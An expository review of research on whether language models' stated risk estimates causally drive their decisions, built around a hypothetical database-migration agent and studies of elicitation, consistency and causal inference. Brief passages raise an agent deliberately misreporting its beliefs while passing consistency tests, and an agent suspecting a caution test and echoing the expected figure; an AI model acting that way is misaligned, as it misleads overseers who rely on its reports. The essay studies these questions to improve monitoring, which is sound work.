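# Measuring whether a language model's stated risk beliefs causally drive its decisions

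## What it means for a stated belief to drive a decision

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text. Companies increasingly run them as agents, so that some of this text consists of actions, such as commands, file edits and messages to other people. Before an agent acts, somebody can ask it how likely the action is to do harm. The probability or rating it gives is its stated risk belief. Its decision is whether it then proceeds, refuses, abstains or asks for approval. Economists and computer scientists have recently begun to study how the two are connected, and in particular whether a change in the belief would change the decision.

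Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database to a new server. An engineer asks it for the probability that the migration will lose data, and it answers 25%. It then stops and asks a human to approve the next step. That choice is consistent with its answer, since a one-in-four chance of losing customer records is a good reason to stop. It would have been just as consistent if the agent had answered 1% and gone ahead.

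The agent's stated belief could fit its choice because the belief caused the choice. In that case, its assessment of the danger made it stop, and it would have carried on with a lower one. But the wording of the prompt could also have caused both. If the migration ticket mentions "irreplaceable customer records", that phrase might raise any probability the agent reports and separately trigger a trained habit of asking permission whenever a task sounds important. Such an agent would have stopped even with a low estimate of the risk. Or the agent could already have been inclined to stop, and then produced a number that made stopping look sensible. People do this too when they convince themselves an investment is safe because they want to make it.

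An agent that states its number before its decision may still fit the number to the decision it is inclined to make, if the prompt has already announced that a decision is coming. A decision the agent has not yet written cannot affect the number, because information in these models flows only from earlier text to later text, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied whether models answer quiz questions or abstain. To guard against fitted numbers, they collected the models' confidence in a first phase that offered no option to abstain. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked for the belief and the decision in separate conversations. Both precautions work against a fitted number,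 but neither removes the influence of wording, because the same description of the case goes into both prompts.

### The routes from prompt to decision

A causal diagram helps distinguish these possibilities. Its four boxes are the prompt, the agent's internal assessment of the risk, the stated number and the decision. An arrow from one box to another means that changing the first would change the second.

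| Arrow | What it would mean for the migration agent |
|---|---|
| Prompt → internal assessment | The agent processes the ticket and forms some estimate of the danger |
| Internal assessment → stated number | It reports that estimate, more or less faithfully, as 25% |
| Internal assessment → decision | The estimate is above some threshold, so it stops |
| Stated number → decision | "25%" now stands in its own text, and it stops because of that |
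| Prompt → stated number | A figure or a tone in the ticket colours the report and leaves the estimate alone |
| Prompt → decision | A phrase in the ticket makes it stop whatever the risk |

A number fitted to a choice already made needs one more box, an early inclination with arrows to both the number and the decision.

There is evidence for separating a model's internal assessment from the number it states. Kumaran and colleagues compared two outward measures of a model's confidence, its verbal rating and the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, with what they could decode from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. Both measures captured only part of the confidence information in the activations. They also distinguish how a model forms confidence from the policy that acts on it, which they model as a threshold. Two agents that both estimate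 a 25% risk can act differently if one stops when the risk reaches 10% and the other stops at 40%.

Evidence also supports the direct arrow from prompt to decision. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had models choose between a safe and a risky investment after viewing images unrelated to the payoffs. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the probabilities that the models reported separately hardly changed.

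### Two causal questions

A belief can drive a decision in two senses, and one can hold without the other. In the first, changing the agent's internal assessment of risk changes its decision, with the reported number free to change as a result. In the second, changing only the reported number changes the decision. One way to test the second is to edit the transcript to read 5% where the agent wrote 25%, then let the agent continue.

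Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, intervened on models' beliefs in two ways. They used three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, playing games with hidden information. They first trained a probe, a simple decoder, to read a model's belief about its opponent from its activations. They then shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, a technique called activation steering. In about 70% of trials of repeated two-action games, steering moved the models' play closer to what a real change of opponent would have produced, compared with 50% expected by chance. For one model in a card game, it did no better than chance. When they instead wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choice of actions changed a great deal, but the models did not reliably win more.

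Words in the prompt moved the decision strongly, while the internal state, as far as the probe had located it, moved it weakly. That qualification matters because Sobotka and colleagues allow that their probe direction may be just one component of a richer representation that guides the action, in which case steering along it would understate the assessment's effect. They also measured the two effects against different baselines, and a move in a card game is quite different from a judgement of harm. The result is a good reason to treat the questions separately, but a much weaker guide to which effect will be larger for the migration agent.

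Someone who monitors an agent by its reports needs to know whether the agent's internal assessment of risk drives its decisions. A stated risk belief can be useful without causing the decision, provided that the same assessment produces both the report and the action. A fuel gauge is similarly useful to a driver even though moving its needle adds no fuel. If the monitor asks for the risk estimate in a separate conversation, the stated number cannot cause the decision, because the agent that decides never sees it. A correlation between reports and decisions is enough for monitoring only while conditions stay the same. If shared wording produced the correlation, a ticket phrased in a new way could change the decision without changing the reassuring number.

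The best way to make an agent more cautious depends on what drives its decisions. A developer could have the agent write down a risk estimate before every step, let a separate checker correct it, and feed the corrected figure back. This works only if the written estimate affects what the agent does next. Training or steering the model to register more danger depends instead on its internal assessment. Telling the agent to seek approval at 10% risk changes its threshold, which may work well but reveals little about whether the written estimate or the internal assessment affects its decisions.

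### Confounding and random assignment

A confounder influences both the stated belief and the decision, making them correlated even if neither causes the other. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025), a paper on surveys of people, gives the example of charitable giving. People who believe that other households donate a lot may donate more themselves. But wealthy or public-spirited people may both guess that others give more and give more themselves, which would produce the correlation even if beliefs about other households had no effect on donations.

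Measuring the confounders and adjusting for them seldom works, as Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues explain. Suppose a researcher collects a thousand migration tickets, records the agent's number and decision on each, and fits a regression with extra terms for confounders such as the ticket's length and whether it mentions a live system. The coefficient on belief can be interpreted causally only if the regression includes every relevant variable, and researchers cannot include variables they have not thought of or cannot observe. Leaving one out can bias the estimate in either direction and by any amount.

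A scenario is one fixed decision problem, and a run is one sampled response to it. Comparing runs of a single scenario rules out wording as a confounder, but the model's reasoning still varies from run to run. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let two models reason about a case and then drew several probability reports from each stretch of reasoning. Differences between the stretches of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the reports on a given case. If the reasoning in one run focuses on a missing backup, that run may therefore produce both a high risk estimate and a decision to stop. Comparing it with other runs will not show whether the reasoning changed the decision by changing the model's assessment of risk or affected the estimate and the decision separately.

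Random assignment prevents this problem. If a coin toss determines which of two versions of the ticket the agent receives, everything else that might affect the decision is, on average, equally common in both groups, including factors nobody measured. A difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version. A researcher can control such a comparison tightly when the subject is a model. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), for example, keeps the scenario, the decision context and the model constant and varies only the human's turn in the conversation, with a neutral message as the baseline for messages that express a cognitive bias.

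A biased message may also be longer, more assertive or more emotional than a neutral one, and any of these differences could shift the response, so the paper's analysis includes a matching step on such features. More generally, randomising a prompt measures the effect of everything in that prompt, so it does not by itself isolate the effect of the belief the prompt was meant to change.

### The notation of potential outcomes

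Let Z be 1 if a run receives one version of the ticket and 0 if it receives the other. Let D be 1 if the agent stops for approval and 0 if it proceeds. Each run has two potential outcomes, D(1) and D(0), which are the decisions the agent would make if Z were 1 or 0. The effect of the wording on that run is D(1) − D(0). This effect cannot be observed because each run receives only one version. But if versions are assigned at random, the share of runs that stop when Z = 1 minus the share that stop when Z = 0 estimates the average of D(1) − D(0), called the average treatment effect.

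Models suit this framework unusually well. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which covers models that stand in for human participants in experiments, treats a model's output as a random variable. Its distribution depends on the model, the prompt, the inputs and the decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word). An experimenter who controls all of these can draw from the same distribution as often as the budget allows. Runs also don't affect one another, because each new conversation starts without memory of the last, whereas a person shown both versions of the ticket already knows the first when reading the second.

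The notation also separates the effect of the stated number from the effect of the internal assessment. D(a, n) is the decision the agent would make with internal assessment a and stated number n in its text. Changing only the number means comparing D(a, n′) with D(a, n). Changing the assessment means comparing D(a′, N(a′)) with D(a, N(a)), where N(a) is the number the agent would report if its assessment were a. An experimenter can set n by editing a line of text. Setting a is much harder because it cannot be edited directly, and a prompt meant to shift it may shift other things too. One solution is to use the randomised prompt as an instrument, meaning that it shifts the assessment and is assumed to affect the decision only through that shift.

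### Whether "belief" is the right word

Researchers who present this kind of work often face questions about the word "belief". *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Hullman, 2026) satirises this with a speaker who replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors", and meets an objection each time. One commenter argued that "belief" implies a consciousness that computers lack and invites people to treat a machine as a person. Hullman replied that she did not want the word applied casually either, but that decision theory conventionally calls the probabilities an agent reports in a decision problem its beliefs. She added that she had never seen anyone object to the term for idealised rational agents.

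A more technical objection is that a language model only predicts sequences of words, so it cannot really know or believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards with how the model comes to achieve it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth about many things as a by-product. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quicker argument, that models seem to know things such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper also gives the best reason for caution about that argument, which is that an internal state can represent something without being a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, which need not be true of other representations. For example, a model writing a ghost story presumably represents the ghost without believing that it exists.

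Defenders of the word "belief" also point out that nobody observes human beliefs directly. Herrmann and Levinstein note that one can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. Smolin and Wilder remark that the stated probabilities of both people and models shift with how the question is asked and break the rules of probability. The parallel between people and models is limited, because a model cannot collect the dollar and there is no particular reason to think it would want it.

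Smolin and Wilder start from an interpretationist view, which holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. They infer a single hidden value from a model's answers to many prompts, and for the most capable models that value predicts further answers well. They concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything. In their statistical model, the hidden value produces both the stated number and the decision, so the two would agree closely even if the stated number had no influence on the decision.

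In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) treat degrees of belief in the ordinary way, as real states that, together with preferences, causally explain behaviour. They find it plausible that language models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual ways of measuring these states would track them even if they exist, since a model could report well-judged probabilities merely by imitating a person who does. This second doubt matters more for the migration agent.

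Causal research needs only a modest definition of belief, and Yamin and colleagues supply most of it. A reported belief counts as a belief if it summarises the information about the outcome that the agent uses in deciding, and if the agent's choices shift systematically as the belief shifts. Neither condition refers to consciousness. Their tests use only observed reports and decisions, and they grant that passing is not proof, since a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport on purpose and still pass. Herrmann and Levinstein set a stronger condition, which they call "use". The model must draw on the representation in working out what to write, which researchers can test by altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes to match. By that standard, the 25% expresses a belief about data loss to the extent that it reports an internal assessment, and that a different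 assessment would have led the agent to a different decision.

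## Eliciting the belief and the decision, and checking that they agree

The way a researcher asks a model for its risk belief and its decision affects the answers. The researcher has to choose the format of the belief, how many times to ask for it, whether to ask for it before or after the decision, and whether to tell the model what the outcomes are worth.

### The format of the belief

The obvious way to elicit a model's risk belief is to ask it for a probability. A probability has a fixed meaning, so a researcher can compare it with how often the harm occurs and work out which decision it supports.

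A danger rating is less precise than a probability. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, asked six models and 100 people to rate danger from 0 to 100 in three simulated tasks: flying a drone through wind, triaging a patient and investing a portfolio. A rating can combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a rating of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm. Two models that perceive the same level of danger may also use the scale differently. Ratings work well for ranking cases within one model, but a researcher can't use them to calculate what the model should do.

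Researchers can also measure a belief without asking the model for a number. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had models answer true-or-false questions with a single letter and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. They relied on this measure for questions about diabetes because the models often refused to state a probability. But a letter's probability may differ from the model's belief. If the migration agent thinks there is a 30% chance of losing data and is asked whether data will be lost, it should answer F every time, so the probability of T would be close to zero instead of 0.3. For the open-weight models, Pal and colleagues also measured the share of 100 sampled answers that matched the model's default answer.

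The choice of confidence measure can reverse a result. Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers with phrases such as "Are you sure your answer to the initial question is correct?" and checked whether the models were more likely to keep answers they were confident in. They scored this from +1, where the tendency to keep an answer always rises with confidence, to −1, where it always falls. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.64 when they measured confidence by sampling and −0.89 when they used letter probabilities.

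### One answer or many

A single rating may not be typical of what a model reports. Sun and colleagues gave each model the same condition 30 times and calculated the standard deviation of its ratings as a percentage of their mean. Averaged over the three tasks, this was 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Qwen3-Max, which reached 52% in the drone task. One rating is therefore enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a poor guide to what Qwen3-Max generally reports about a drone flight.

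Decisions also vary between runs. Repeating the decision prompt in fresh conversations distinguishes an agent that stops in six runs out of ten from one that always stops. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, reduces this variation and makes results easier to reproduce, but it also hides how close a decision was.

A model's reasoning varies from run to run, and its reports vary with it, so an average over runs describes the model's typical belief about a scenario, which may not be the belief that accompanied a particular decision. To check how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions from reports that followed the same stretch of reasoning as the decision, and from reports that followed a different stretch of reasoning about the same case. Reports from a different stretch had some predictive value, but those from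 the same stretch generally predicted decisions better, sometimes much better.

### When to ask

If the researcher asks for the risk first, the question may create the belief it was supposed to measure, because the migration agent may not have had any estimate of data loss until then. The answer also stays in the conversation. After writing 25%, the agent may stop to be consistent with that answer, even though it would have carried on if nobody had asked. Yamin and colleagues cite experiments in which asking people for their beliefs affected what they did next.

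The same thing seems to happen in models. Pal and colleagues found that requiring models to state their confidence made most of them more consistent about which answers they defended, and they suggest reducing inconsistency by having a model state its belief before it acts. This is useful to developers, but it complicates the work of researchers who want to know whether beliefs guide decisions when nobody asks about them, because asking produces some of the agreement.

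Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, measured how large this effect can be. Their models played invented characters in the trust game, in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to a stranger. The stranger receives three times that amount and chooses how much to return. Beforehand, the researchers asked each model how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount a character sends. They compared the predicted ordering with the ordering in play using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. Adding the model's own predictions to the game prompt raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma 2 27B.

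They also supplied slightly altered predictions. Play matched these poorly, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08 for the same three models, so the Llama models did not simply follow whatever ordering the prompt contained. The correlations are rough, though, because they come from 50 characters and several of the traits have only two or three levels.

If a model is asked for its belief after it decides, the decision can influence the belief. In Sun and colleagues' drone task, the model rated the danger only after the flight, once it had reviewed a log of its own moves and collisions. A reckless route that ended with the drone hitting a wall could therefore raise the rating. In the triage task, the model rated the patient's risk at every step, and the researchers used the last rating before the decision. In the portfolio task, the model gave its rating and then its allocation in a single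 reply. A link between rating and decision could therefore have a different cause in each task.

Asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, stops either answer from influencing the other. This works best when the two prompts are identical apart from the final request. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of a future event and then, in another prompt, asked them to bet on it. In the sample betting prompt they print, they give the model the market's odds, which are not in the belief prompt, and tell it to form its own estimate before comparing that estimate with the odds. When the model bets, its estimate may therefore differ from the one the researchers recorded.

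### Stating the payoffs

If the researcher tells the model what each outcome is worth, the correct decision follows from the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder used this to write the same decision problem in three ways. In the first, the model should act if the probability of an event is above a threshold t. In the second, it can take a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. In the third, the penalty for wrongly failing to act is r times the penalty for wrongly acting. A model that believes the event has probability p expects to gain pr − (1 − p) from the bet, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). The penalties in the third version give the same threshold. With r = 9 and t = 10%, for example, the model should act in all three versions if it thinks the probability is above 10%.

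When the prompt states the payoffs, the test also measures arithmetic and obedience to instructions. Smolin and Wilder found that the probability at which weaker models started to act varied with the version of the prompt, and was often higher when the prompt described the action as a bet. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they plotted. Pal and colleagues checked for the same problem by having their models bet on a fair coin at unfair odds. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly, while Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of four trials.

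Payoffs can also depend on the report itself. Economists often pay people for accurate probabilities under a rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy. If the penalty is the squared error, someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. Yamin and colleagues think it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive, but they tried describing such a penalty in the prompt. The reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did between repeats of the ordinary prompt, while those of Llama-4 Scout changed considerably more.

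### Inferring utilities from beliefs and choices

Realistic tasks usually don't specify the payoffs. The migration agent, for example, isn't told how many minutes of delay are worth one lost customer record. The researcher can try to infer this trade-off from the agent's behaviour. Let p be the probability of losing the data, L how bad that loss would be, and c how bad it is to stop and ask for approval. An agent that minimises expected loss stops when pL > c, or p > c/L. If it switches from proceeding to stopping at a stated risk of 10%, it is acting as though losing the data were ten times as bad as stopping.

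This inference assumes that the agent acts on the 10% probability it states. If it reports double its internal assessment, it actually switches at 5%, and the implied ratio is twenty. Its statements and choices would be the same in both cases, so they cannot distinguish an agent that overstates risk from one that reports risk accurately but dislikes data loss to a different degree.

Sun and colleagues measured each model's "risk attitude" by sorting decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and estimating the average category the model would choose at each danger rating. They averaged these estimates over the whole range of ratings to get one boldness score. A model that merely gives high danger ratings more readily will get a bolder score, because its decisions look aggressive relative to its own ratings. The score is a good description of how a model's ratings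 relate to its choices, but it is less clear whether it reflects a taste for risk.

A language model may not have a stable utility function. A utility function can represent preferences only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes tests by Tak and colleagues in which language models widely violated these axioms, although models that used more reasoning violated them less.

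Yamin and colleagues don't specify a utility function, but they require the value of an outcome to depend only on the action and on what turns out to be true, not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, any behaviour would be rational under some utility function. An agent that stops whenever a ticket contains the word "irreplaceable" could place a high value on stopping for such tickets. But the restriction also excludes some reasonable behaviour, since a sensible doctor might defer more often for a frail patient than for a healthy one with the same probability of disease.

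### Studies that found agreement

Yamin and colleagues had GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout diagnose patients. The cases came from records of heart disease and diabetes and from two expert-built statistical models of fever and crying in children. Each model assessed 200 cases from each set five times. It gave the probability that the patient had the condition, and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

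The sufficiency test checks whether a model's stated risk summarises all its information about the danger. For example, the migration agent might stop on some of the tickets it rates at 25% and proceed on others. If the tickets it stopped on turn out to lose data more often, its decisions contain information about the danger that the 25% rating left out.

All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers trained a predictor of the true diagnosis on the stated probability alone, then added the model's action as a second input. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout and by about 5% or 6% for the other models. The reduction was much larger for heart disease (16%) than for fever (2%).

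The models did better on a test of monotonicity, which is whether choices shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift, six were compatible with a weak one, and only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly violated monotonicity. The stated probabilities were therefore informative about the models' choices, but incomplete. The probabilities were also incoherent in a way that had little to do with decisions. Yamin and colleagues compared each model's overall probability of disease with the average implied by its probabilities for separate groups of possible symptoms, and found large mismatches even in models that did well on the other tests.

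Smolin and Wilder used more prompts and allowed for error in each answer. They chose three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In each, they gave nine models 500 cases and asked for 16 outputs per case, consisting of three reports of probability and 13 decisions. They assumed that a single hidden value z, between 0 and 1, produced all 16. For a yes-or-no decision, their model is

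logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). The parameter β measures how sharply the decision responds to the hidden value. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, which gives its threshold.

They estimated z for new cases from the reports alone and used it to predict the decisions, then used the decisions to predict the reports in the same way. Their main measure was the chance of ranking two cases correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. The most capable models scored above 0.90 overall, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 across settings, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Allowing a second hidden value did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, one stated probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which is encouraging for studies that can ask only one question.

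Sun and colleagues fitted an ordered logistic regression to each model's decisions in each task. If Y is the category of the decision, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the most aggressive, and x is the danger rating divided by 100, then

logit Pr(Y ≤ k) = θₖ − βx.

The four values of θₖ mark the boundaries between categories, and a negative β means that higher ratings go with more cautious decisions. The estimate of β was negative for every model in every task. Decisions were also consistent within a narrow band of ratings, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice 99.7% of the time and Grok 4 did so 80% of the time.

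Only five of the six models kept the same order from cautious to bold across tasks, although the paper reports that the ranking was stable. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, and with it included, the drone ranking had no statistically significant correlation with the others. The 100 human participants ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models clustered in a narrow band. But six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people even if they came from the same distribution.

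### Studies that found conflict

In Pal and colleagues' betting test, seven models gave probabilities for 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and then placed bets. A model that gives an event a higher probability than the market's should bet that it will happen. No model bet in line with its stated beliefs consistently. The best did so 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs most of the time. In most cases, the bet sizes were further from the optimum than betting nothing would have been, at least when the instructions called for cautious betting. Each model still mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the stated goal, so the bets were not random.

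Risk aversion cannot explain this, because it should make a model bet less without making it switch sides. Learning from the market's odds does not easily explain it either, because a model that moves its estimate partway towards the market's stays on the same side of it. If the model moved almost all the way, it would have little reason to favour either side. Since the prompt required a bet, small influences could then determine which side it chose. One such influence may be the worked example in the sample prompt, in which the bet is on "Yes". This is speculative, but an experimenter could test it by switching the example to "No".

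Pal and colleagues' other test, in which they challenged models' answers, gave milder results. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were fairly consistent about defending answers they were confident in, scoring 0.84 and 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44, although it was stronger on most of the questions.

They also found that beliefs changed incoherently as evidence arrived. They gave models part of a patient's record, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then supplied the rest. The new probabilities differed considerably from what Bayes' theorem implied, given the models' own earlier answers. For all but one model, the new probabilities predicted the diagnosis less well than those based on the partial record.

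For the trust game, Mannekote and colleagues asked models how many dollars different kinds of people would send. The median correlation between these answers and actual play was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Explaining the rules first did not help. In a longer version with a fixed opponent, most models' forecasts of their own play became less accurate the further ahead they looked.

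*The Personality Illusion* found a similar gap for personality traits. Models' answers to questionnaires did not reliably predict their behaviour, and instructing a model to adopt a personality changed its answers much more reliably than its behaviour. When a model chooses between options, the attribute it names as most important is also often not the one that best explains its choices, even when an observer can predict those choices from the options' attributes.

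### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | When the belief was collected | What counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 (two settings), DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout | Separate conversation | The action adds no information about the outcome, and choices shift steadily with belief |
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | Separate prompts | One hidden value predicts the other answers |
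| Sun and colleagues | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | After the task, during it, or in the same reply | Decisions become more cautious as ratings rise |
| Pal and colleagues | Seven, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separate prompt without the market's odds | The bet is on the side the belief favours |
| Mannekote and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 27B | Before the game | Predicted and actual orderings match |

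Model capability probably explains part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder found a clear trend with capability when they held the tasks and tests constant, and the models in the trust game study are small or old by current standards. But capability cannot explain all of it, since GPT-4o bet perfectly on coins but still bet against its own forecasts, and Grok 4, a much newer model, was among the least consistent in Sun and colleagues' study.

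Some of the tests are also stricter than others. Most of those that found agreement check whether a model acts more often, or more cautiously, in cases where it reports a higher risk. Pal and colleagues' betting test is stricter because each bet must match whether the model's stated probability is above or below the market price. Suppose a model states probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70% for three events but bets as though they were 15%, 30% and 60%. If the market price is 40% for all three, the model should bet on the second and third events according to its stated beliefs, but it bets only on the third. It therefore acts against its stated belief on one of the three events, even though its stated probabilities and the ones implied by its bets rank the events in the same order.

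Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation. Their weaker models' actions varied with the hidden value in all three versions of a problem, but the thresholds were in the wrong places and depended on the wording. A researcher who checked only the order would have called these models noisy but reasonably consistent, and missed the inconsistency in their thresholds. The strongest models did well on both order and thresholds, so Pal and colleagues' result may not hold for them. Running the betting test on the same nine models would show whether it does.

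The tasks also matter, partly because they involve different kinds of belief. The probability that a patient has kidney disease is directly relevant to whether to screen that patient. A belief that older people are more trusting is a generalisation about a population, and a model playing a particular 70-year-old may never use it. Likewise, a model that describes itself as conscientious on a questionnaire may never use that belief in a particular task. These studies show that self-descriptions and forecasts of one's own behaviour can be unreliable. That gives less reason to doubt that a specific risk estimate affects a specific decision. The migration agent's 25% is more like the patient's probability of kidney disease.

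### Why agreement does not show causation

Even perfect agreement between a model's stated risk and its decision would not show that the belief causes the decision. An agent that makes no assessment of danger could base both on the number of alarming phrases in the ticket. It could report a risk of 5% plus ten percentage points for each phrase and, by a separate rule, become more likely to stop with each additional phrase.

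This agent passes every test above that showed agreement. It passes the sufficiency test because the ticket contains exactly two alarming phrases whenever it reports 25%, so whether it stops on a given run is pure chance and adds no information about data loss. It satisfies monotonicity because it stops more often when its number is higher. A single hidden value, the number of phrases, accounts for all of its answers, and an ordered regression would show a strong relationship between its ratings and its caution. But changing its reported number from 25% to 5% would not change how often it stops.

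An interpretationist could reply that the number of phrases is this agent's belief about risk, since it predicts everything the agent does. The original tickets can't settle this. But if a new ticket mentions in flat, technical language that the last three backups failed, the agent reports 5% and carries on, so its belief and decision still agree perfectly even though both are badly wrong.

Sun and colleagues measured consistency over 30 repetitions of each of three conditions (low, moderate and high risk) in each task. A model that gave a fixed rating and a fixed decision in each condition would score close to 100%, even if the rating had nothing to do with the decision. Their regressions are better because they used 100 trials with varying conditions, but the conditions still influenced both the ratings and the decisions.

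Comparing repeated runs of one scenario would remove the influence of the conditions, but some models' ratings hardly vary between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave identical ratings every time in two of the three tasks. If the stated belief never varies, its correlation with the decision is undefined.

### Why a weak correlation does not rule causation out

A belief that really does drive decisions can also appear unrelated to them. One reason is noise in the report. Suppose the agent's internal assessment is A and its stated number is A plus a random error that has no connection with the decision D. Then

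corr(report, D) = corr(A, D) × √λ,

where λ is the share of the variation in reports that comes from real differences in A. If λ is 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.42. Averaging several reports helps. With k reports, λ becomes kλ/(1 + (k − 1)λ), so averaging five raises it from 0.5 to 0.83 and brings the observed correlation up to about 0.55. But this works only for random errors. If the agent never reports a risk below 5%, asking it a hundred times will not reveal which of its 5% answers really mean 0.1%.

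Noise may also explain some of the failures Yamin and colleagues found. If reports are noisy versions of the internal assessment, tickets with a reported risk of 25% will have a range of internal assessments. The agent will stop more often on tickets where its internal assessment is higher, and those tickets will lose data more often. Its decisions then add information that the reported risk lacks, even though both come from the same assessment. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they combined several answers into one hidden value, the decisions of capable models typically contained little additional information.

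The other reason is that the migration agent's utility function is unstated. If the agent stops whenever the risk exceeds 10%, and every ticket in the sample has a risk between 20% and 40%, it will always stop. The correlation will show no effect, although a risk of 5% would have changed its decision every time.

Differences in stakes can even reverse the correlation. Suppose that losing a test copy of the database is five times as bad as stopping, while losing the live database is a hundred times as bad. An agent that minimises expected loss should stop at risks above 20% for the test copy and above 1% for the live database. So it will proceed at a 15% risk to the test copy but stop at a 3% risk to the live database. The agent is less cautious on the ticket where it states the higher risk, even though it has followed its beliefs exactly. Analysing each level of stakes separately would fix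 this, provided the researcher knows what the agent considers to be at stake.

Repeating the questions can reduce noise, and stating the payoffs can help to estimate the threshold. Neither removes confounding, so the researcher still needs a way to shift the belief at random.

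## Ways to shift a risk belief without telling the model anything false

A manipulation meant to shift a model's risk belief should be truthful, leave payoffs and instructions unchanged, and be something the researcher can assign at random. It should also move the belief, which the researcher can check by asking the model for its belief afterwards.

The third test matters because economists usually explain decisions by preferences and constraints as well as beliefs, as Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues point out. Suppose a researcher adds a line to the migration ticket saying that losing customer records would ruin the company. The agent may still put the risk at 25%, but it now has more reason to stop. If its decision changed, the researcher would learn nothing about the effect of its risk belief.

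Researchers can easily randomize which information a model receives. This fails only when the information depends on the case, for example if risky migrations come with warnings and safe ones don't.

### False risk reports

The simplest manipulation is a made-up report. In half the runs, the researcher tells the agent that a scan found a 60% chance of data loss, and in the other half that it found a 2% chance, although nobody ran a scan. The researcher can set the two figures as far apart as they like while keeping the rest of the ticket the same.

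Deceiving human participants is an ethical problem. Whether lying to a language model can wrong it depends on the model's moral status, which is disputed. False reports also have a practical drawback, because the model may detect them. An agent with access to the server can inspect the backups and logs and find nothing to support the scan. Even without access, it may doubt a 60% risk with no stated cause.

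If the agent ignores the report, its belief doesn't move and the experiment is uninformative. It is worse if the agent reacts to the falsehood, for example by stopping because somebody seems to have tampered with the ticket or because it suspects a test of its caution. Suppose the 60% report makes the agent suspicious in a tenth of runs, and it stops in each of those runs when it would otherwise have proceeded, while the 2% report never makes it suspicious. The 60% report will then raise the share of runs that stop by ten percentage points, even if the agent's risk assessment has no effect on its decisions. Asking for its belief afterwards may not reveal the problem, since an agent that suspects a test could repeat the 60% as the answer that seems to be expected.

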